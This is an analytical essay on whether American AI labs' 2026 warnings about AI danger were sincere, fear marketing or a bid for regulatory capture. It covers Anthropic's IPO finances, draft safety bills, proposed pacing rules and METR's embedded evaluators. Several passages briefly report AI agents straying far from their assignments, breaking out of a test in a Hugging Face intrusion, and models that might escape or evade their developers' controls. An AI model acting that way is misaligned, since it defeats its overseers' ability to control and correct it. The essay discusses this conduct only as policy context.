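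In *Dear AI Companies*, published in June, the writer Cal Newport asked readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its F-150 pickup trucks might burst into flames. Newport meant to mock Anthropic, but his example is also a problem for the theory that fear sells AI, because nobody thinks such a report would sell trucks. The theory has to explain why AI is different. The usual answer is that catching fire doesn't make a truck more useful, whereas a model that can hack into a bank can presumably also do difficult programming. Serazio (2026) made a similar argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in *Fortune* in October.

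A warning can advertise an AI system's power if the danger comes from an ability buyers want, but not every danger does. Mythos was dangerous because it was good at finding security flaws, which is also what a security team would pay for. The agents in Amodei's September essay strayed far from their assignment, which is a defect to a business that wants an agent to handle its invoices. His main example was also an OpenAI system, so advertising its raw power would have promoted a competitor. He could have used the 1970s tactic of making buyers afraid of a competitor's product, but he treated the episode as a problem for the whole industry, including Anthropic.

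### Do warnings bring in customers?

Danger attracts attention. According to 爱范儿, Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more views than the post announcing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had 136 million. Anthropic has also used danger in paid advertising. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July commercial about asking "hard questions" about AI. Anthropic would be unlikely to pay for such an ad if it thought talk of danger drove customers away, although the ad may be promoting the company's seriousness more than the model's strength.

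Mythos is the strongest case for the theory. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Sleepy (2026), in *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑*, points out that on the programme's page Anthropic first warns that there is no way back and then lists a price of $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Access began with a small group that included Amazon Web Services and Apple. By June about 150 organisations had access, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Fudan University. The frightening announcement and restricted access seem to have helped attract important customers. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and the buyers were organisations that could test whether the model found real flaws in their systems.

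Ordinary customers can test a model even more easily. Hayward's article opens with complaints that GPT-6 forgets instructions and rewrites text it was told to leave alone. A co-founder of the programming tool OpenCode said that some of his team had gone back to the older GPT-5.6 Sol because the new model doubled their spending and wasn't worth it. These users switched to the weaker model even though OpenAI had just said that AI might need slowing down. Reputation might persuade customers to try a model, but it doesn't explain well why they keep paying for it. In the same hostile post of August 30 that set terms for talks with Washington, Yuyuan Tantian (2026) attributed Anthropic's spread to technical strength and reported that 39 percent of developers worldwide used Claude Code, its programming tool.

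Sleepy also describes groups offering or spending money to spread alarm about AI. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying group, which would not name its funder, had offered her money to read her audience a prepared script saying that AI would soon destroy humanity. She refused. The Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, spent $8 million on advertisements in favour of regulation. On the other side, Build American AI offered creators $5,000 for each optimistic post. None of Sleepy's examples shows a frontier lab paying someone else to spread alarm, and the only named buyer of alarm, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for restrictions on the labs.

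### Do warnings raise the share price?

The *Financial Times* counted words about risk, regulation or restrictions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's public statements and found 5 per 1,000 at Anthropic and 0.6 at OpenAI, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Anthropic used such words about eight times as often, and by June it was also worth more, at $965 billion against OpenAI's $852 billion in March. That fits the theory, but the comparison covers only two companies, and investors had a simpler reason to like Anthropic.

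That reason was revenue. Wang reported for Reuters in August, in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*, that Wall Street was valuing the company on what it might sell in 2028, which was unusually far ahead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Could Seek $2 Trillion Valuation in Record IPO* quotes an investor who reasoned that a company growing 800 percent a year ought to trade at 30 times revenue "at the incredibly low end", which came to $3 trillion. Fortune (2026) calculated that a $2 trillion company valued like its peers would need annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion. None of these calculations adds a premium for AI's danger. Belief in that danger could still have raised the 2028 forecast, since anyone convinced that AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity may also expect it to sell very well.

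On September 14, 凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology channel of the Chinese portal Phoenix, reported a disagreement among editors at the American site TechCrunch in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？*. Kirsten Korosec thought that the warnings might be unintentional showing off, and that the AI market could reward danger that would lower a normal company's value. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents suggested that the companies had not fully mastered their own models, and did not look like polished publicity. He joked that Anthropic's lawyers must be working out how to tell investors that the product might destroy humanity and that this would be bad for business.

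A company that sells shares in the United States has to disclose the material risks it knows about, and shareholders can sue if it hides them. So a chief executive who believes AI is dangerous has a legal reason to say so before an IPO, apart from any wish to raise the share price.

### The *Global Times* and Huxiu cannot both be right

The *Global Times* investigation *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published on September 18, said that Amodei's essay had appeared the day after Reuters disclosed Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the slowdown story fitted the timing of the IPO and could recast any weakening in revenue growth as "responsible leadership". The Huxiu blogger had written two days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had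 both postponed their planned 2026 listings.

Huxiu was right about OpenAI. In June the company had hoped to list between September and the end of the year, but by August 21 it was looking at 2027, according to a Bloomberg story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman then confirmed to *Fortune* that OpenAI would not list in 2026, according to *科技巨头呼吁AI减速，马斯克、奥特曼等罕见赞同* (影子备忘录, 2026), which also said that Anthropic was still actively preparing its own listing. Anthropic went public on November 19, so the *Global Times* was right, and Huxiu wrong, about the company that mattered most.

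But the coincidence of dates is much weaker than the *Global Times* made it sound. Anthropic's bankers had been telling investors since August that the company could raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion. On August 24, nearly three weeks before the essay, eWeek's *Claude's Maker Could Pull Off the Biggest IPO in History, Surpassing SpaceX* repeated the figures from the *New York Times*, and on August 30 Yuyuan Tantian mentioned the race toward a record IPO. Coxon's resignation four days before the essay appeared is at least as good an explanation for its timing.

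Anthropic was also preparing to go public for the whole period from June 1 to November 19. A company that talks about risk as often as Anthropic does was bound to issue several warnings in that time, whether or not it was thinking of its share price. It had already issued warnings before June, including a 53-page report in February on the possibility of a model escaping control and its Mythos announcement in April. The timing would be stronger evidence that the warnings were marketing if they had begun when the company filed, or had become much more frequent afterwards.

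The Huxiu blogger does mention the quiet period before an American IPO, which could support the marketing theory. Companies avoid promoting themselves to investors during this period, and both labs had stopped publishing new revenue figures. But an essay about AI's dangers can still describe how capable the models are becoming.

The two accounts also attribute different motives to the companies. In the *Global Times* version, Anthropic is growing fast, wants a high price for its shares and has no intention of slowing down. In Huxiu's version, the companies do want to slow down, because they can't afford to continue. The blogger imagined an AI counterpart to the 1987 treaty under which Washington and Moscow scrapped their intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union was already in decline when it signed. With an AI treaty, the labs could blame governments for weak revenue and cancelled listings.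 A critic can't simply combine the two charges, because evidence that Anthropic was expanding supports the first and undermines the second.

### What Anthropic's accounts showed

Anthropic's finances became public on November 2. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (*Fortune*, 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth fell to about 47 percent from about 144 percent. The company had an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit in the second quarter. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), not money spent running the business.

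The Huxiu blogger was partly right about this. They had noted that the price of a token had fallen by more than half, and that selling twice as many tokens at half the price brings in the same revenue but doubles the cost of producing them. Anthropic's sales grew far faster than that, but its costs caught up with them. The larger claim, that the company was looking for a dignified retreat, fits badly with its commitment to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is around 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The *Global Times* had already listed some of the contracts, including $45 billion with the data-centre company Nscale, $35 billion with another, Lambda, and about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX.

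Zhang was right that growth would slow. But growth of 47 percent in three months is still more than fourfold in a year if it continues, so there was little to excuse. Anthropic mainly blamed its operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts. Caution also did not stop it from releasing products that autumn. On September 23, eleven days after the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models, as 钛媒体's *OpenAI、Anthropic同日模型大战，“是兄弟就砍一刀”* reported.

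The idea of safety as an excuse fits OpenAI better. Altman said in September that 2026 was the wrong year to go public given the state of AI safety, but reports of a delay to 2027 had been circulating since mid-August. The TMTPost columnist thought Altman may have put safety ahead of raising money, or may have doubted that investors would buy shares in a company whose agents had just broken out of a test. The dates are consistent with both explanations, since the Hugging Face intrusion came in July, before the first reports of a delay. If investors were the reason, though, danger was lowering OpenAI's price, and fear marketing works only if danger raises it.

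### When fear costs money

Anthropic's warnings may already have hurt its sales. After the June 12 export-control order on its two newest models, the company withdrew them from all customers, including Americans. Critics told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic had helped bring this on by talking so much about danger. The order cited national security and a specific capability, so the talk was at most a contributing cause. But the warnings were supposed to win government favour, and they did not prevent an order that took the company's best products off the market until July 1.

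The market's reaction in September is harder to judge. The Huxiu blogger wrote that investors around the world lost heavily after the warnings, and blamed fears of slower AI investment, a jump in the yield on 30-year American government bonds, and a rise in oil prices caused by tension in the Middle East. That account alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, so any losses from the warnings fell on other companies, such as those that supply the labs with chips and data centres.

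Two months later, Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its IPO at $83 each, for about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The history on Huxiu gives $93.5 billion, which matches that amount plus the extra 15 percent that banks can usually sell in an IPO. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, so the offer price implied about $1.5 trillion. The offer valuation was a quarter below the bankers' August figure and about 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue, well short of the 30 times that one investor had called the low end. Two months of warnings had not lifted the price above the August estimate, though slower growth and higher costs are enough to explain the gap.

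Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week and then recovered. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and on December 4 *Fortune* put the shares about 45 percent above the offer price. Other news may have affected the price, but investors had time to sell after the announcement, and the price suggests that few were worried about a modest delay.

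## Would a slowdown let the leading labs write the rules?

A warning can benefit a company even if it doesn't increase sales, as long as it leads to rules that competitors find harder to follow. Chinese analysts accused the American labs of this within a week of Amodei's essay. Like the containment charge, this one could be true even if the labs' warnings were sincere.

### From racers to rule-setters

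Zhang Xiaorong, the institute director who thought the slowdown suited Anthropic's share sale, also made the main argument about rules in the *Global Times* investigation of September 18. He said the front-runners wanted "to convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers", and so to move from racing to setting the rules. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University's China Institute, said stricter tests, outside audits and compliance requirements would slow competitors more than the leaders, because established companies can absorb the cost and later entrants can't easily find the money. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences called the affair a fight for the power to define the rules of the global AI industry.

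The argument is stronger because a technical lead may disappear within months, since competitors can hire a lab's researchers, work out its methods or distil its models. A legal advantage lasts until the law changes. The best time for the leading labs to seek one is while regulators still depend on them to explain how to test frontier models, because the official tests will then probably resemble the ones those labs already run.

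Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy is fairly close to Zhang's. In his November essay, Amodei described a "Race to the Top", in which a lab adopts a responsible practice and market pressure pushes the others to copy it. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He conceded that this works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others. So Anthropic openly wants to be ahead, partly to shape how other companies behave. Zhang also charges that the resulting rules would serve the company that shaped them.

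### Butter, margarine and rivals' costs

The *Global Times* linked the charge to George Stigler, an American economist and Nobel laureate. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. He explained this in terms of supply and demand. A few firms each stand to gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they organise and lobby politicians, who need money and votes. The millions of customers who each lose a little mostly don't notice.

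Stigler listed what an industry might want from the state: subsidies, price-fixing, control over new entrants, and help against substitutes, as when butter producers want the government to suppress margarine. Free open-weight models are likewise substitutes for the models that labs charge people to use. As an example of control over new entrants, Stigler pointed out that America's Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

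Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, provided it raises competitors' costs more. Suppose a leader sells *q* units, a rule adds *c* to its cost per unit, and competitors' higher costs push up the market price by *p*. The leader gains roughly *q* × (*p* − *c*), so it profits from the rule if *p* is larger than *c*. A lab that volunteers for expensive rules therefore hasn't proved its sincerity, because it may expect to profit from them.

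However, a rule can help incumbents and still be good. Certifying a new airliner is very expensive, which protects Boeing and Airbus from newcomers, but certification also helps prevent crashes. Stigler's theory gives a reason to examine who drafted a rule and whom it covers, but it doesn't replace that examination.

### The same charge in Washington

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in 2025, repeated the charge in September, and the *Global Times* quoted him approvingly. He told the labs to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", according to The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson. Sacks also denied that METR, the likely evaluator, was independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson added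 that Anthropic's Claude had written nearly all of the column.

The cartel charge differs from Liu's point about compliance costs, because a cartel can profit without shutting anyone out. By agreeing to slow down, the labs would save on the enormous cost of racing each other. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to develop better models more slowly looks similar. Amodei had wanted government support for the labs' discussions "for antitrust reasons". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that by September 14 Sacks was also saying that the labs didn't need Washington's permission to slow down. That is true of a lab that slows down on its own, but not of the coordination among rivals that creates the legal risk.

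Some writers outside the right shared the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. Karpf wrote that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while people invited in by a lab cannot. Sacks thought the danger of capture meant Washington should leave the labs' plan alone, whereas Noah and Karpf wanted someone other than the labs to write the rules.

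### Illustration: an audit bill of $200 million

To illustrate Liu's point with an invented figure, suppose that tests, audits and resident evaluators cost every covered lab $200 million a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so it would pay about 0.3 percent of its revenue. A lab with $1 billion in annual revenue would pay 20 percent, and it would need $20 billion for the cost to fall to 1 percent.

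This rule favours the leader, and exempting small labs solves only part of the problem. If a lab has to pay once its models come close to the frontier, it must find the full $200 million just as it becomes a serious competitor. It might prefer to stay below that threshold or sell itself to a larger company.

Still, a lab near the frontier has larger expenses than audits. The *Global Times* itself reports that Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon Web Services over ten years. That averages over $10 billion a year for one supplier, or fifty times the imagined audit bill. A newcomer already struggles to compete unless it can raise money on this scale, in which case it can also pay for audits. Liu's argument applies best to a lab that gets close to the frontier cheaply, as Chinese open-weight developers try to do, because audits would take up a larger share of its budget.

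A rule that lets regulators order a company to withdraw a model could also favour closed labs, even if compliance cost nothing. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but an open-weight developer can't take back weights the public has already downloaded.

### Illustration: a wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's November proposals also included a rule that works against the leading lab. A lab that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. He recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

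That is about as long as the lead over the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), estimated from benchmark scores that it trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Suppose a leader finishes a new model on day 0 and a follower finishes an equally good one on day 90. The table shows the leader's head start in using such a model for research.

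| Length of wait | Only the leader waits | Both wait |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 90 days | 90 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | None | 90 days |

Unless the follower has to wait too, the leader gives up most or all of this head start. It doesn't lose its whole lead, because its researchers can keep using the older model in the meantime. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *W* days sets the leader back by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. A 90-day wait sets it back 18 days if *s* is 1.25, and 45 days if *s* is 2. At 1.25, waiting that long for each of five generations of models would use up a three-month lead. The Straits Times reported that METR had found AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. The speedup from one model to its successor is probably smaller.

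The real lead may also be longer than three months, because Raschka compared public models and the leading labs have stronger ones that they haven't released. Parekh reports that Amodei put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. A 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown by American labs would also leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal, which would help preserve the American lead. However, the wait applies to research use, so if the leader sold its new model during those months, a competitor outside the law's reach could try to use it for research before the leader was allowed to.

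Whether the wait would favour the leading American lab depends on how Congress defined the models it covers. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version applies to a model that advances the frontier. If Congress adopted that wording, an American lab that merely caught up would not have to wait, so only the leader would be delayed. If Congress instead compared each new model with the same lab's previous one, every American lab would wait and their order would tend to stay the same. Zhang's phrase "lasting institutional barriers" fits the second wording much better.

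Neither wording would bind a developer in China. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer is to tighten export controls, and he asked Congress for three bills: MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. These would raise Chinese rivals' costs far more directly than an audit would. The *Global Times* also reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than the American share, and said that no barrier could stop them. If that's right, American safety law can protect the leading labs only where the American government can keep competitors out.

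### June: regulation turns on its advocate

Anthropic was asking for rules before the dispute over pacing began. Until 2026 it mainly supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which required labs to publish safety information. On June 10 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this approach was inadequate. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, which followed the example of aviation, qualified outside bodies would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block it or withdraw it from use.

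Two days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that took Anthropic's two newest models off the market until July 1 and barred even the company's own foreign engineers from using them. The Chinese financial outlet 融中财经 (2026), in its TMTPost article *讽刺：Anthropic求监管，第一个被监管“反噬”*, called it ironic that Anthropic had begged for regulation and become its first victim. The headline uses the word 反噬, which describes something turning on its master.

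The episode is good evidence that Anthropic didn't control its regulator in June, since a company that did would be unlikely to lose its best products for almost three weeks. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic was trying to achieve, because an attempt at capture can fail, and because Amodei had asked for tests, outside assessors and a legal standard, none of which the government used.

融中财经 argued that the marketing explanation no longer held up by then, because rivals and respected researchers were all saying the same thing. Agreement among rivals makes it harder to believe that each was merely advertising itself, but it barely weakens Sacks's theory, because a cartel needs its members to agree. The outlet also named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneers who run no frontier lab, and their warnings are harder to explain with either theory.

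### October: the confidential draft

A better test of the charge came on October 16, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws.

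Sacks objected that the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, which he warned would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. Training costs support his warning. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly the practical speed of a good 2023 data-centre chip, needs about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price keeps falling while the threshold is fixed.

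Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft bill did too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim thought the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have outweighed its safety concerns.

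Both objections are consistent with the charge that the leading labs would write the rules. A low threshold with mild duties puts little burden on the leader but creates paperwork for many smaller companies. A high bar for blocking a model protects the company with the most valuable models, and after June, Anthropic had an obvious interest in a high bar. The *Global Times* had relayed the claim that leading firms propose regulation partly to avoid stricter oversight, and the draft is the best evidence for that claim.

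Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the company was still working out whether the ideas in the pacing essay could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply but finds it inadequate, because a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it will settle for. Anthropic soon promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

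OpenAI's proposals from June have a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that would make its system work. A company that wanted only to escape state regulation would likely write its proposal the same way.

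### November: what Amodei asked Congress for

The principles that Amodei published on November 30 are harder to read as regulatory capture. Parekh writes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most startups. In September Amodei had suggested setting the pace either by limiting the computing power that labs use for capabilities research or by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security. He now preferred the thresholds. A shared limit on computing power would work much like a cartel's production quota, whereas a lab facing a capability threshold can move ahead of its rivals by making its model safer.

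Amodei also proposed that public agencies, or outside testers they license, examine frontier models, and that the government be able to block internal training runs as well as releases. Parekh calls this close to "a license to train" and notes that, unlike the October draft, it would not require an imminent danger. The labs would have to assess each model's risks from the start of training or internal use and disclose serious incidents. Amodei did ask for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, which would protect Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic from a repeat of what happened in June.

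Amodei also reversed the draft's position on the states. Any federal law, he wrote, should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. In September Erickson had treated silence about liability as a sign of capture, because a large company can easily absorb audits while the cost of lawsuits grows with the harm its products do. Amodei now wrote that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability. A company that wanted cheap rules for protection would have little reason to volunteer either concession, though Amodei made both after the leak had embarrassed Anthropic.

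Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture too. In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, while the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Amodei's text, because those businesses are nowhere near the frontier. It could become a good objection later. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and if Congress shared that worry, it might extend the rules to them.

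The plan is weakest on who would decide how near the frontier is near enough, which capabilities count as dangerous and which testers deserve a licence. Few people outside the labs and the nonprofits around them have the expertise, and Erickson expected the agency's advisers to come from groups that Anthropic's investors fund. A law can only partly address this, by having the government pay the testers and by restricting moves between the agency and the labs. In Stigler's example, airlines benefited from their regulator for decades after Congress created it, so a sound statute in 2027 would not settle the matter.

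On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but Parekh points out that they named no government role and no means of enforcement. Sacks's word "cartel" fits such a private agreement better than it fits Amodei's plan, which would put an agency in charge.

The labs had not written any binding rules by December. The accord they signed at the White House on September 29 was voluntary, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported little enthusiasm for his proposals outside Anthropic. In September, Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington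 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and are preparing a broader bill, which Trump would still have to sign.

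## Do the American labs act as if they believe their warnings?

Without binding rules, any restraint the labs showed that autumn was voluntary, so their conduct is useful evidence of what they believe. The *Global Times* applied much the same test in its September 18 investigation, arguing that a company that truly believed frontier development should slow down would act accordingly, and that Anthropic had not.

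### Motive, belief and cost

The American labs' commercial interest in having their warnings believed is a good reason to check those warnings, but it doesn't make them false. The labs' leaders may also be sincere, even if commercial interest has shaped what they think, because people easily believe things that make their own work important.

One way to test sincerity is to look for costly signals, which are actions that give credible evidence of a belief because people who did not hold the belief would lose by taking them. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree, even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as weaker applicants find the degree harder to get.

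Suppose a safety measure costs a lab *c* and brings it a commercial gain *g*, such as good publicity or influence in Washington. A purely commercial lab takes the measure only if *g* exceeds *c*. A lab that believes its own warnings also values the reduction in danger, at *v*, so it takes the measure if *g* + *v* exceeds *c*. The two labs act differently only when *c* lies between *g* and *g* + *v*, because both would take a less expensive measure and neither would take a more expensive one.

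Stopping alone may well be ruinous, and it could leave most of the danger in place because competitors would carry on. Roger Dearnaley gave a numerical example in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if another lab does. Stopping alone would then double the chance of disaster, from 20 to 40 percent.

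This reasoning is convenient, since every lab can think of itself as the careful one. But it means the *Global Times* test is too simple, because a lab might keep racing out of either fear or greed. Smaller sacrifices, which a lab can make without dropping out, are better evidence of whether it believes its warnings.

### What the staff said, and what it cost them

Jacob Coxon made the clearest personal sacrifice. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after four months, and employees' shares begin to vest after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". As a researcher, he probably gave up a valuable stake, since investors already valued the company at nearly $1 trillion. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he wasn't using the publicity to move to a competitor.

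Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and would benefit if fear raised their value. But he had accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives too, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote the company.

In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post and replies from two people who still worked at Anthropic. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

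Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising models that may outperform their supervisors, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

Hubinger and Marks gave up less than Coxon. They kept their jobs, which matter more if AI is dangerous. Still, a marketing department would be unlikely to announce that the company had no plan for its central problem. Newport reacted to Hubinger's reply with outrage in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders took the warnings as a reason to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and said he would soon introduce a bill to do both.

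Critics complained that Coxon gave no details. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Fortune (2026) noted that he named no decision-makers who had ignored warning signs. This is a fair objection to using his account as evidence of negligence. It matters less here because his main claim was about what his colleagues believed, and he had worked with them for three years.

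He was also more restrained in interviews than the post suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure but never fake. He agreed with part of the Chinese complaint, saying that the labs sometimes showed "excessive paranoia of China" and that this helped them justify pushing ahead.

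All this is strong evidence that some staff mean what they say, but staff don't decide when to train or release a model. Anthropic has always attracted people already worried about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the danger is real.

Coxon's and Marks's accounts of executives are second-hand. Coxon wrote that many executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If so, they understate the danger in public, whereas fear marketing would require them to overstate it.

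The evidence about Amodei himself is better. He writes in his November essay that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, and links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he co-wrote that year. Anthropic did not exist then, so he was not yet selling Claude. That makes it hard to believe he invented the worry for commercial reasons, though he could be exaggerating it now.

### METR's badges and Anthropic's black ink

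Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators was the first that outsiders could check, and Anthropic kept it within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

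METR sent six people to Anthropic, where they got company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions the evaluators publish. The company can, however, require redactions.

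On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said so at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment about what that evidence shows.

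Anthropic explained that the redacted material could "accelerate other AI developers". A lab would hide such material if it feared recursive self-improvement or if it wanted to protect trade secrets. The redactions are therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, though they show how much an outside reader can learn from the arrangement.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had answered no in September, before the access began, arguing that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding its equity or depending on it financially, but METR could meet those criteria and still be reluctant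 to embarrass friends.

The access Anthropic gave METR is some evidence that the company believes its warnings, though Gyges and Karpf are right that METR is not equivalent to a bank supervisor. Anthropic let in people who could publish unflattering findings, and their first report came out two weeks before the company's stock market listing. A purely commercial firm might also have invited inspectors to reassure regulators and customers, but it would probably have waited until after the share sale or kept a veto over publication.

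### Anthropic's delays in November

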